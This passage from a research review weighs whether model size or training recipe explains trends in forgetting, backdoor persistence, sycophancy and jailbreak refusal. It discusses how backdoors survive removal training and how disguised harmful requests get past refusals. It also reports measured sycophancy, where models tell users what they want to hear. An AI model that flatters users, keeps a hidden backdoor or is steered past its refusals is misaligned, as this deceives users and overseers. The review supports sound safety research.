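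As in the poisoning experiments, both trends could also come from faster learning rather than a tendency to return to a pretrained state. When Ji and colleagues taught models the unwanted behaviour first and the desired one second, larger models again rebounded more. This result fits elasticity if pretrained behaviour lies somewhere between the two trained behaviours, but it fits faster learning equally well.

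They tested resistance separately by saving three checkpoints during fine-tuning and training each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. But the two losses come from different sets of answers, and the earlier checkpoint's answers may have been easier to predict. The average gap was similar for Llama 2 7B (0.024) and Llama 2 13B (0.022), so this test shows no sign of a size trend.

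### Keeping a skill learned after pretraining

Better evidence for an effect of size comes from image classifiers. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained three vision transformers (5.7 million to 86.7 million parameters) and five ResNets, an older kind of image network (14.0 million to 62.6 million). They trained every model on the same 14 million images 90 times, with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. They then taught each model to distinguish five kinds of object (Task A), then five others (Task B).

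While learning Task B, the smallest transformer lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on Task A, and the largest lost less than 0.5%. Unequal pretraining can't explain this gap. A learning rate that happened to suit only one size is also unlikely to explain it, because the researchers tried several rates for Task B and compared the best trade-offs each model could reach.

Size helped only after pretraining, and ResNets that learned Task A from scratch showed no clear improvement as they grew. However, those ResNets differ in depth, and *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width has a large effect on forgetting, so the negative result may not apply to models that grow wider.

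Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting, which kept falling across checkpoints saved between 50,000 and 250,000 steps. Ramasesh and colleagues found no case in which more pretraining made forgetting worse. If the larger models in a family are also pretrained for longer, a plot of forgetting against parameter count would make both benefits look like effects of size.

The models retained the pretraining task much less well than Task A. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, accuracy on that task fell from 47.7% to 30.2% in the largest transformer, from 27.2% to 0.9% in the smallest, and from 44.6% to 0.3% in the largest ResNet. Larger transformers retained more, but architecture mattered at least as much as size.

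The evidence for language models is less consistent. Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined accuracy rose with size, but larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so this result alone doesn't show that they forget less. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes how size could reduce forgetting: under the same training setup, a large model keeps part of what it learns from a rare task until the task comes up again, while in a small model, updates from common tasks undo it. But *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and found the same trade-off between new and old abilities at every size. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites work in which larger language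 models forgot more.

### Damage to general abilities

Springer and colleagues found that a 1B model did worse after instruction tuning when its pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. Model size can't explain this decline because they compared checkpoints of the same model. With longer pretraining, its benchmark scores after tuning fell to about the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining, even though they tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

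The fine-tuning problem seen in the 1B model didn't appear in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Comparing them at equal tokens would suggest that larger models withstand fine-tuning better. But 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, and the problem appeared in the 1B model at about 2,500. If that ratio determines when the problem appears, the 7B model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point, and larger models would have no advantage at equal tokens per parameter.

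The checkpoints in this comparison all came from one training run, so the learning rate had fallen further in the later ones. TinyLlama's checkpoints probably have the same problem. To avoid it, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions worsened after fine-tuning at a given learning rate. Adding random noise to the weights also harmed models more the longer they had trained, so the fragility isn't specific to any fine-tuning task.

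They explain this with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. After noise of strength γ, learning the nth feature changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

where σₙ is the feature's strength and d is the width of the network. A strong feature can improve predictions by more than the noise costs. Once σₙ drops below 2dγ², each further feature makes the disturbed network worse, although the undisturbed one keeps improving.

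| Study | Outcome | Larger model | Longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | How fast a taught behaviour disappears under opposite training | Faster, but equal training not shown | Faster |
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Task A accuracy lost while learning Task B | Less lost, with equal pretraining | Less lost |
| Springer and colleagues | General ability after fine-tuning | Damage at 1B but not at 7B, up to 3 trillion tokens | More damage |

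These results are compatible, because a model could retain Task A well and still lose much of its general ability. But "larger models resist fine-tuning" could refer to any of the three outcomes, and the direction of pretraining length's effect depends on which outcome is measured.

### Experiments that vary both

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing model size and pretraining length together. It reports more than 80 pretraining runs, using models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and 4 billion to 192 billion tokens. With the usual optimizer, AdamW, models again became more fragile as pretraining continued. The main comparison across sizes uses about 800 tokens per parameter for every model, so larger models also train on more tokens and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

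They approximate forgetting, the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning, as

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is how far fine-tuning moves the weights and κ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. A large model could forget less because its weights move less or because its loss surface is flatter. The approximation holds only for small moves. For larger ones, Springer and colleagues found considerably more damage than curvature predicts.

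Training choices can change κ even when model size and token count stay the same. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens with an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss. Fine-tuning on code then raised its pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 under AdamW. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final decay also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. If the learning-rate result holds at larger sizes, the lower peak rates usually used for larger models would make them more fragile. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as a factor.

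Spare capacity might connect model size and pretraining length. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model pretrained close to saturation can't take in new information without overwriting old information. Capacity grows with parameters, and longer training uses more of it, so a 1B model could be nearly full after 3 trillion tokens while a 7B model still had room. Spare capacity can't be the full explanation, since Watts and colleagues changed forgetting fivefold without changing model size or pretraining length.

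*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) shows how the effect of model size can depend on what else increases with it. In small image networks that differed only in width, early training on random labels left narrow networks permanently worse at a task they learned later, but hardly affected wide ones. Harwani and Zheng also trained language models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, increasing the data along with size. Early training on code, mathematics or another language still raised these models' final loss on English at every size. Some of that harm is probably just the result of less training on English, which made up 87.5% of training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others.

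*DETER* (2026) reports a size trend in a measure closer to safety. It suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining and counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to restore it. For the same loss of general ability, suppression could make restoring the knowledge take more tokens in larger models. Suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, so if the larger models trained for longer, their suppression phase was also longer.

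### Why the results don't carry over directly to backdoors

If long pretraining makes a model's original behaviour harder to change, a backdoor added later by fine-tuning could be harder to insert, or it could disappear quickly as the model returns to that behaviour. This effect, called elasticity, is therefore a poor explanation for backdoors that persist in large models, because it predicts less persistence.

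Task A is a closer parallel to backdoors, since the models learned it after pretraining and were then trained on something else. If backdoors behave like Task A, more parameters and longer pretraining would both make them last longer, and pretraining length could account for part of the trend that Hubinger and colleagues reported.

The better parallel may depend on the data used to remove the backdoor. Training on triggered prompts with normal answers resembles Ji and colleagues' test, where the second dataset contradicted the first. Clean training without the trigger, as in the Llama backdoor replication, resembles Task B, which was unrelated to Task A. If so, longer pretraining could make a backdoor harder to remove for a defender who doesn't know the trigger and easier for one who does.

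Fragile general abilities could also make a backdoor look stronger than it is. Suppose a defender stops removal training once a model has lost 5% of its capability. A model with very long pretraining may reach that limit after fewer steps, with more of its backdoor left, even if each step weakens the backdoor as much as in other models.

The prediction from elasticity reverses when a backdoor enters during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' poisoned corpora, because the backdoor is then part of the behaviour the model returns to. Similarly, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found, in experiments mainly on 135-million-parameter models, that mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining helped ordinary skills learned from that data survive later fine-tuning.

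## Sycophancy and refusal: differences made by training recipes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The claim that it grows with model size goes back to tests Anthropic built in 2022. In each question, a user gives a short biography that reveals an opinion, then asks the model about the same subject. For example, a language researcher rejects a claim about the field, then asks whether the model agrees with that claim. A model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time.

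Perez (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, reported that models' tendency to repeat back the user's preferred answer rises steeply with size. The rise also appeared in models trained without reinforcement learning, and adding reinforcement learning hardly changed it. If this held for language models in general, sycophancy would come from pretraining and grow with size, and post-training would matter little.

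### OpenAI's base models

The writer nostalgebraist ran one of the tests, which covers opinions about language research, on OpenAI models. The base models, which had no training after pretraining, hardly favoured the user's opinions.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | None | 48% |
| davinci (larger than curie) | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
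| text-davinci-001 | Supervised fine-tuning | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 93% |

An OpenAI employee later measured 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The largest jump in the table, 35 points, is between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, which are the same size and had the same kind of fine-tuning. nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI had changed the fine-tuning data.

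Several people tried to explain why Anthropic's base models behaved so differently. A co-author of the paper suspected that the difference came from the scoring method. The paper counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. A model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question would score 55% by nostalgebraist's method but 100% by the paper's. When nostalgebraist rescored the models using the paper's method, the results were very similar to the earlier ones.

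The prompts also differed slightly, in that only Anthropic's ended with the assistant starting to say which answer it believed was best. Adding those words moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% in a later run, and moved a newer base model from 53.5% to 52.6%. Both changes are far too small to close the gap.

In related work, Anthropic had fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning so that they behaved as if they had just read 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. Perez said the paper had not used this step on its models with "zero steps" of reinforcement learning. If it had, those models would not really have been base models, and the trend across sizes might simply have come from larger models being better at imitating a polite assistant.

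The remaining possible explanation is the pretraining data, which neither side tested. The paper suggests that web text contains many conversations between people who share a view. If Anthropic's corpus had more of these conversations than OpenAI's, and larger models learned the pattern better, both results could be right. Base models may also be sensitive to how a conversation is set up, and one author acknowledged that the team had tested them with only one basic prompt.

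OpenAI's models look like the exception, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of Google's PaLM in which base models with 62 billion parameters or more were sycophantic. Sycophancy grew with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. OpenAI's davinci has 175 billion parameters, so small size can't be why it avoided sycophancy.

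### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Some of the disagreement may come from using one word for two behaviours. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints, following five lineages from base model through post-training. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so differences in size can't explain the results.

In one test, the prompt contained a claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's guess or a professor's opinion. For each question they calculated

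gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

both without the claim and with it. The fall in the gap, which they call the push, measures how strongly the claim influenced the model. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a claim has a push of 1.5 in two models, one with a gap of 1 will switch and one with a gap of 3 won't, although the claim influenced both equally. The rate at which models change their answers therefore mixes influence with how firmly a model held its answer to begin with.

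In one test, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. In the other test, the user objected after the model had answered, and base models largely kept their answers when the objection gave no reason or alternative. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally confident in those answers.

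Anthropic's 2022 tests put the user's opinion in the prompt, so they are closer to the first of these tests. This makes agreement in a base model less surprising than it seemed. A study that tested only how models respond to objections would find that post-training creates sycophancy. Neither result shows how much either behaviour depends on model size.

### Newer measurements by size

Recent studies of factual questions mostly find less sycophancy in larger models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that user opinions led larger models into error less often, and that Qwen models were the most easily swayed. Larger models were also more accurate. A model usually favors the correct answer by a wider margin when it has learned that answer well, so user opinions may have influenced the larger models just as much but changed their answers less often.

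This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because that test was about opinions on disputed questions. A larger model's extra knowledge helps it resist a false claim about chemistry, but a question about the state of language research may have no correct answer.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small vision-language models score fantasy characters and found that size accounted for 92.7% of the variance in their sycophancy rates. The published p-value implies that this figure is based on only six models, and they came from different developers. *SyPS* (2026) measured how sensitive models were to social cues in the prompt. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive, but models between 7 and 14 billion parameters varied widely.

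*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found the opposite trend on hard mathematics problems, where stronger models followed wrong hints more often. GPT-3.5 followed none of the wrong hints on the hard problems, but followed 24 to 32% of them on easier ones. The paper's explanation is that a wrong hint can mislead a model only if the model is able to build an argument towards it. The evidence is slight, with only eight failures analysed in detail, and the paper compares models by capability rather than known parameter count.

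Training can greatly change a model's sycophancy without changing its size. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, through its training and measured how often its answers to open-ended questions validated the user. The rate was 18.9% after mid-training, 80.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.2% in the final model. On posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the rate went from 4.7% to 62.0% and then to 52.7%. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the rise, before the preference training that people usually blame. But the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of the question was already 90.7% in the base model and ended at 95.2%.

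If differences in fine-tuning data across released chat models are even a fraction as large as this, they could easily produce a size trend. None of these newer studies holds the training recipe constant while varying size.

### Refusal in twelve models

The most common claim about refusal is that larger models are safer. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised to get past refusals. The table shows how often ten of the models complied. The last column subtracts confused replies, which were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer.

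| Model | Parameters | Plain | Disguised | Disguised, minus confused replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
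| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

Within both Qwen2.5 and Llama, compliance with disguised requests falls steeply as size grows. But Phi-3.5-mini, from Microsoft, complied less than half as often as the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B and half as often as the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Mixtral complied much more often than the 70B models. It uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, and its result fits the size trend better if one counts only those. But it is also the oldest model in the study, which could explain the result too.

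Disguising the requests seems to hurt small models most. It added 59.0 percentage points to the compliance rate of the smallest Qwen model and 10.8 to that of the largest. Much of this difference comes from where each model started. Pal therefore also compared log-odds, using

s = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

where p₁ is the compliance rate for plain requests and p₂ the rate for disguised ones. The shift s was between 1.7 and 2.9 for every model, with an average of 2.33 for the small models and 2.00 for the large ones. Even that small difference almost vanishes if the judge wrongly counts 1% of safe replies as harmful and misses a tenth of harmful ones.

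### Serving, sampling and the judge

Pal's models differed in how they were run as well as in size. Those under 8 billion parameters ran on a local graphics card with their weights compressed to 4 bits, while the larger models ran on commercial servers. The steepest drop in the Qwen family, from 51.2% to 12.6%, coincides with the switch from the local card to commercial servers. Compression can weaken refusals, and a hosted service may add its own filters.

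Pal says that running the same model both locally and through a hosted service would settle this, but that the study didn't do so. A separate part of the study, on whether a user's location matters, comes close. There, a hosted version of Qwen2.5 7B complied with an average of 48% of disguised requests, compared with 51.2% for the local version. The requests differed slightly between the two parts, but were probably about as hard, since DeepSeek V3, which was hosted in both, complied with about 12% each time. Serving therefore explains little of the gap between the 7B and 72B models. Hosted Phi-3.5-mini complied with 30%, a little worse than the local version.

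The sampling settings also differed. Phi-3.5-mini always chose its most probable next token, the Qwen and Llama models sampled with some randomness, and the hosted models used their providers' settings. This could have helped Phi, but it can't explain differences between the two small Qwen models or between the two small Llama models, because the models in each pair used the same settings.

Those two pairs are the study's cleanest comparisons of size, since the models in each pair also came from one generation and were run the same way. Compliance fell by 19.6 points from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B and by 11.8 from Llama 3.2 1B to 3B. But the automatic classifier that judged whether replies complied was least reliable on these pairs. One person checked about 80 replies per model and agreed with the classifier more when the compliance rate was lower. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance,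 was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B.

Small models often produce muddled text, and a classifier may mistake it for compliance. Pal tested the worst case by assuming that the classifier always makes this mistake, and the last column of the table gives the results. The drop from the 0.5B to the 7B Qwen model then shrinks from 19.6 points to 0.8, and the drop between the two Llama models from 11.8 to 4.5. The drop to the 70B models remains large. By these figures, Phi keeps its lead over models of its size, at 16.2% against 36.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, although Pal says that it doesn't.

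The drop between about 7B and 70B is probably real, but parameter count may not have caused it. The Llama comparison mixes two generations, and developers may have given their largest models more or better safety training. Distillation can also differ by model size, as it does in Gemma 2.

### Studies that found no clear trend

HarmBench, a widely used set of safety tests from 2024, covered model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a family. According to Pal, HarmBench concluded that training data and procedure matter more. Pal suggests that the two studies may differ because HarmBench included few very small models. But the steepest fall in Qwen2.5 was between 7B and 72B, almost exactly HarmBench's range, so this can't be the main reason. HarmBench used one sampling rule for every model and included attacks tailored to each model,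 which may be harder for a large model to resist than fixed disguises. Pal also cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek in which one automated attack worked about 33% of the time at 1.5B and 55% at 32B.

Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, found no clear size trend either. They tested about 40 models on M-ALERT, their benchmark of about 15,000 harmful prompts in each of five languages. Llama 3.2 3B gave safer answers than several models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the safest model overall had 9 billion. Of two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 97% of the English prompts and Cohere's Aya 23 to only 69%.

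Many of the chat models that Friedrich and colleagues examined gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, which leaves little room for size to make a difference. The link between larger size and safer answers was clearer among base models. Size may therefore help somewhat before post-training, and safety training may then hide the effect. Llama 3.2 3B did slightly worse than the 8B model of the previous generation, which the researchers take as a sign that capacity still matters when safety training is good.

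### One training recipe at three sizes

Comparing released models can't separate the effect of size from that of safety training, because developers chose both. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from DataDecide, a suite of small base models with known training data. They gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples, and the same preference training. They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests and measured how often the model failed to refuse.

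For their main corpus, they used base models of three sizes, with three pretraining runs per size. They post-trained each run four times, giving twelve models per size. They also post-trained DataDecide's 1B models from 24 other corpora, and replaced the safety examples for some of the 1B models. For reference, the last row of the table shows OLMo 2 1B after successive stages of its own post-training, measured on the same requests.

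| What changes | What stays the same | Share of replies that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 150M, 300M, 1B | Corpus and post-training | 78%, 70%, 49% |
| Safety examples | 1B size and pretraining runs | 49% with the original set, 25% with another |
| Corpus (25 versions) | 1B size and post-training | 46% to 66% |
| Post-training stage of OLMo 2 1B | The pretrained model | 25% after supervised fine-tuning, 39% after preference training, 43% after reinforcement learning |

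Larger models refused more often under the same post-training recipe, and the ranges for the three sizes barely overlapped. This result is better evidence for an effect of size than any comparison of released models. But pretraining also grew from 38,157 steps at 150M to 69,369 at 1B, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count.

Replacing the safety examples at 1B lowered the rate by 24 points, nearly as much as the 29-point fall from 150M to 1B. The new set was the same size as the old one (110,800 of about 866,000 fine-tuning examples) and had the same number of refusals of harmful requests. Chang and colleagues had expected the new set to make the models less safe, but it also lowered the rate on two other corpora, from 52% to 36% and from 52% to 38%. A developer who changed only the safety examples between a small and a large model could therefore create or hide a size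 trend.

Even with identical safety training, differences among the 25 corpora accounted for about half of the variance in how often the 1B models failed to refuse. Chance differences between training runs accounted for the rest, so comparing one model of each size can be misleading even when the recipe is the same.

The comparison between size and safety data also depends on an imperfect classifier, which missed many refusals. Human readers confirmed only 53% of its non-refusals across the 25 corpora, compared with 76% for the models with the new safety examples. Multiplying the classifier's two non-refusal rates by these shares gives 26% and 19%, a gap of 7 points. On the main corpus alone, readers confirmed 75% of the non-refusals under the original safety examples, which would make the gap about 17 points, but that 75% is based on only ten replies.

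The size trend could change in the same way if the classifier's accuracy depends on model size, as it seemed to in Pal's study. Failing to refuse also doesn't always mean giving a harmful answer, since a 150-million-parameter model may attempt most of the requests and still write little that anyone could use.

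## Study designs that can separate size from training

The size trends in memorization, poisoning and refusal come from five kinds of study, which differ in how many rival explanations they can rule out. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it can rule out | What can still vary with size |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of models from different families | Almost nothing | Developer, data, architecture, release date and every stage of training |
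| Comparison within one family | Differences between developers | Training tokens, distillation and post-training, wherever the developer changed them by size |
| Regression over many released models | Recorded differences that don't closely follow size | Anything undisclosed, and anything that nearly always changes with size |
| Controlled suite | Differences in corpus and recipe | Tokens per parameter, learning rate and network shape |
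| Factorial experiment with randomized insertions | Also differences in token count, and in how predictable the test passages are | How well the learning rate suits each size, network shape, and chance differences between runs |

The order of these designs is only rough. Qwen3's base models were all pretrained on the same data, so comparing them may be more informative about the effect of size than a regression over a hundred poorly documented models.

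A factorial experiment like Hubble, which trains every combination of model size and corpus size, can estimate the effect of each separately and show whether the effect of one depends on the other. A suite like Pythia gives the effect of model size at only one token count.

### Regression over released models

Testing released models is much cheaper than training a suite, so one approach is to collect many of them and use regression to try to separate the effects of size and training. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this for capability in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They gathered 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and predicted their scores on 12 benchmarks. They started with parameter count and training tokens as predictors, then repeatedly added whichever other predictor reduced the error most, until none reduced it further.

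The candidates included architectural details, such as the number of layers, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data. Many developers don't publish those shares, so the researchers also estimated them by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorting the texts by type. For web text, the estimated shares had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones.

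Adding the extra predictors to size and tokens reduced prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is the benchmark closest to safety. The average prediction error on it fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage points, and models that wrote more web-like text scored lower.

Better prediction doesn't show that the features in the regression cause the results. A feature might improve prediction only because it identifies a careful developer or a recent release, and Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments. They ran a few, training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the regression, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. All of these models were the same size, so the experiments don't test the regression's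 estimate of the effect of parameter count.

Separating N from D is particularly hard because developers tend to increase them together. When the number of tokens per parameter varies only a little, the regression does return two slopes and not just their sum, but the standard error of each is larger by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between log N and log D. The factor is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. Across the four GPT-Neo models, ρ² is about 0.9, which makes the standard error 3.2 times as large as it would be if token counts were unrelated to size. The errors in the two slopes also tend to go in opposite directions, so a regression that overstates the effect of size will usually understate the effect of data.

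Rewriting the earlier formula shows what would help:

y = c + (b_N + b_D) · log N + b_D · log(D/N)

Only variation in D/N can separate b_D from the sum. Suppose a researcher trains ten models at each of two D/N ratios, using the same sizes at both, and results have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The standard error of b_D is 7.4 points per tenfold change in tokens if the ratios are 20 and 40, and 1.7 if they are 20 and 400, the pair that Kricheli and colleagues give as an example of a good design.

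Kricheli and colleagues warn that runs at a single ratio can't show what percentage of an improvement comes from size and what percentage from data. Even 12 ratios weren't enough when they all lay between 1 and 5. On one corpus, a formula fitted to those runs implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.36, while the same formula fitted to a wider grid implied 0.68. They measured only loss, in models of at most 77 million parameters, but the problem comes from the study design and would affect a safety score too.

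Pooling many families gives a wider range of training tokens per parameter (D/N), but the families may not follow the same scaling law. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that all five parameters of the Chinchilla formula often differ dramatically between families. Fitting a separate constant for each family, as in Bowen and colleagues' poisoning study, can't account for differences in slope. Fitting separate slopes would require more models than most families have, since within-family fits often use only three to five models, according to a passage quoted in *Sloth* (2024).

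### How noise limits a trend line

Suppose a researcher trains one model each at 1B, 10B and 100B, and repeated runs of the same recipe would give scores with a standard deviation σ of 5 points. The standard error of the fitted slope is

σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is log N for each run and x̄ is the average. The three values of x are 9, 10 and 11, so the sum is 2 and the standard error is about 3.5 points per tenfold change in size. Three runs per size raise the sum to 6 and bring the standard error down to about 2.0. A true slope of 5 points would be hard to tell from zero with three runs, but would probably show up with nine.

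That calculation treats the noise as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from how far the results lie from the line, and three runs are barely enough for that. The slope would have to be at least 12.7 times its standard error, or about 45 points here, to be significant at the usual 5% level. With nine runs, it would have to be only 2.4 times its standard error.

Adding one model at 100 million parameters would reduce the standard error from 3.5 to 2.2, almost as much as two extra runs at every size would. Trained on the same number of tokens, it would use a thousandth of the compute of the 100B run. But the trend has to remain a straight line down to 100 million parameters, which is doubtful for anything that small models can hardly do.

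Extra runs also don't remove errors that all runs of one size share, such as those caused by an unsuitable learning rate. If those errors also had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error with three runs per size would be 4.1.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much pretraining varies by chance. They added nine runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the random seeds for the starting weights and the data order. Average accuracy was mostly stable. But two of the ten runs at 410M had sudden spikes in training loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest, while none of the 40 smaller runs stood out in this way. A researcher with one run per size would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing a bad 410M model and perhaps concluding that the trend reverses.

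Even the stable runs often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between two runs of the same size, corrected for chance, was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Five points of noise is an overestimate for most large capability benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7B models that differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation of the final scores ranged from 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, to 2.04 on COPA, which has 100. All ten models were trained on data in the same order, so the full variation is probably somewhat larger.

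Fine-tuned behaviour can vary much more. In Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiment, three 1.7B models trained with the same recipe had success rates between 24% and 84%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that fine-tuning runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test (3.4 points) would suggest. Social bias may also vary between runs. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a measure of gender bias averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. The expected spread was 0.05 if the seed didn't matter.

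Some noise comes from the test and can be reduced without any new training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of the same trained models on small mathematics tests. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this noise. Scoring the probability of the correct answer, instead of pass or fail, can also help. On a coding benchmark, Madaan and colleagues found that this change raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 7 to 124.

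Researchers who can't do extra training runs can roughly estimate the noise from the last few checkpoints of one run, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes. But those checkpoints share their starting weights and data order, so they might all come from a run that went wrong early, like the two at 410M.

### The cost of a factorial experiment

By the formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, training a 1B-parameter model takes 6 × 10^20 operations on 100 billion tokens and 3 × 10^21 on 500 billion. Training an 8B-parameter model on the same amounts of data takes 4.8 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^22 operations.

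| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| 8B | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 24.0 × 10²¹ |

Total training compute is about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs, and the 8B model with the larger corpus accounts for three quarters of it. The other three models alone could give one estimate of b_N and one of b_D with a quarter of the compute. But they couldn't show whether the size effect is the same with the larger corpus, and testing that is a main reason for using a factorial design.

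Doing all four runs three times each would triple the cost, but doing only the three cheapest runs three times each would raise it by about half. The second option would provide three runs per size for estimating the size effect at 100 billion tokens, but the estimate at 500 billion would still depend on a single 8B run.

Hubble's eight models needed about twice the total compute above because Wei and colleagues trained each combination with and without the inserted texts. A 1B model took 1,130 GPU-hours per 100 billion tokens, and an 8B model took 7,620. If training time grows in proportion to tokens, the eight models needed about 105,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what the whole project used.

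One training run can serve many experiments, which makes its cost easier to justify. The Hubble team inserted books, biographies and test questions into the training data of the same models. To check that these didn't interfere with each other, the team also trained three 1B models with one category of inserted text each, and these behaved like the model trained with all of them. But inserting thousands of passages doesn't replace extra runs, because it makes the measurement of one model more precise without showing how a second model trained the same way would turn out.

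### Checkpoints and continued training

Replacing the 100-billion-token run with a checkpoint saved at that point in the 500-billion-token run would save only a sixth of the training compute in the design above, and the checkpoint isn't equivalent to a finished model. Developers usually lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that a checkpoint from the middle of such a run was trained at rates chosen for a later endpoint. With Hubble's settings, the rate at 100 billion tokens would be about 0.00037 in the longer run and 0.00004 in the shorter one. That ninefold gap could cause a difference between the two models.

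Keeping the learning rate constant and lowering it only at the end largely avoids the problem. The researcher does one long training run, then branches off a short "cooldown" wherever a finished model is needed. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a cooldown lasting less than 20% of training could match the final loss of the cosine schedule. Training both model sizes to 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 billion tokens would take 8.1 × 10²² operations with separate runs, but 3.8 × 10²² with two long runs and 20% cooldowns.

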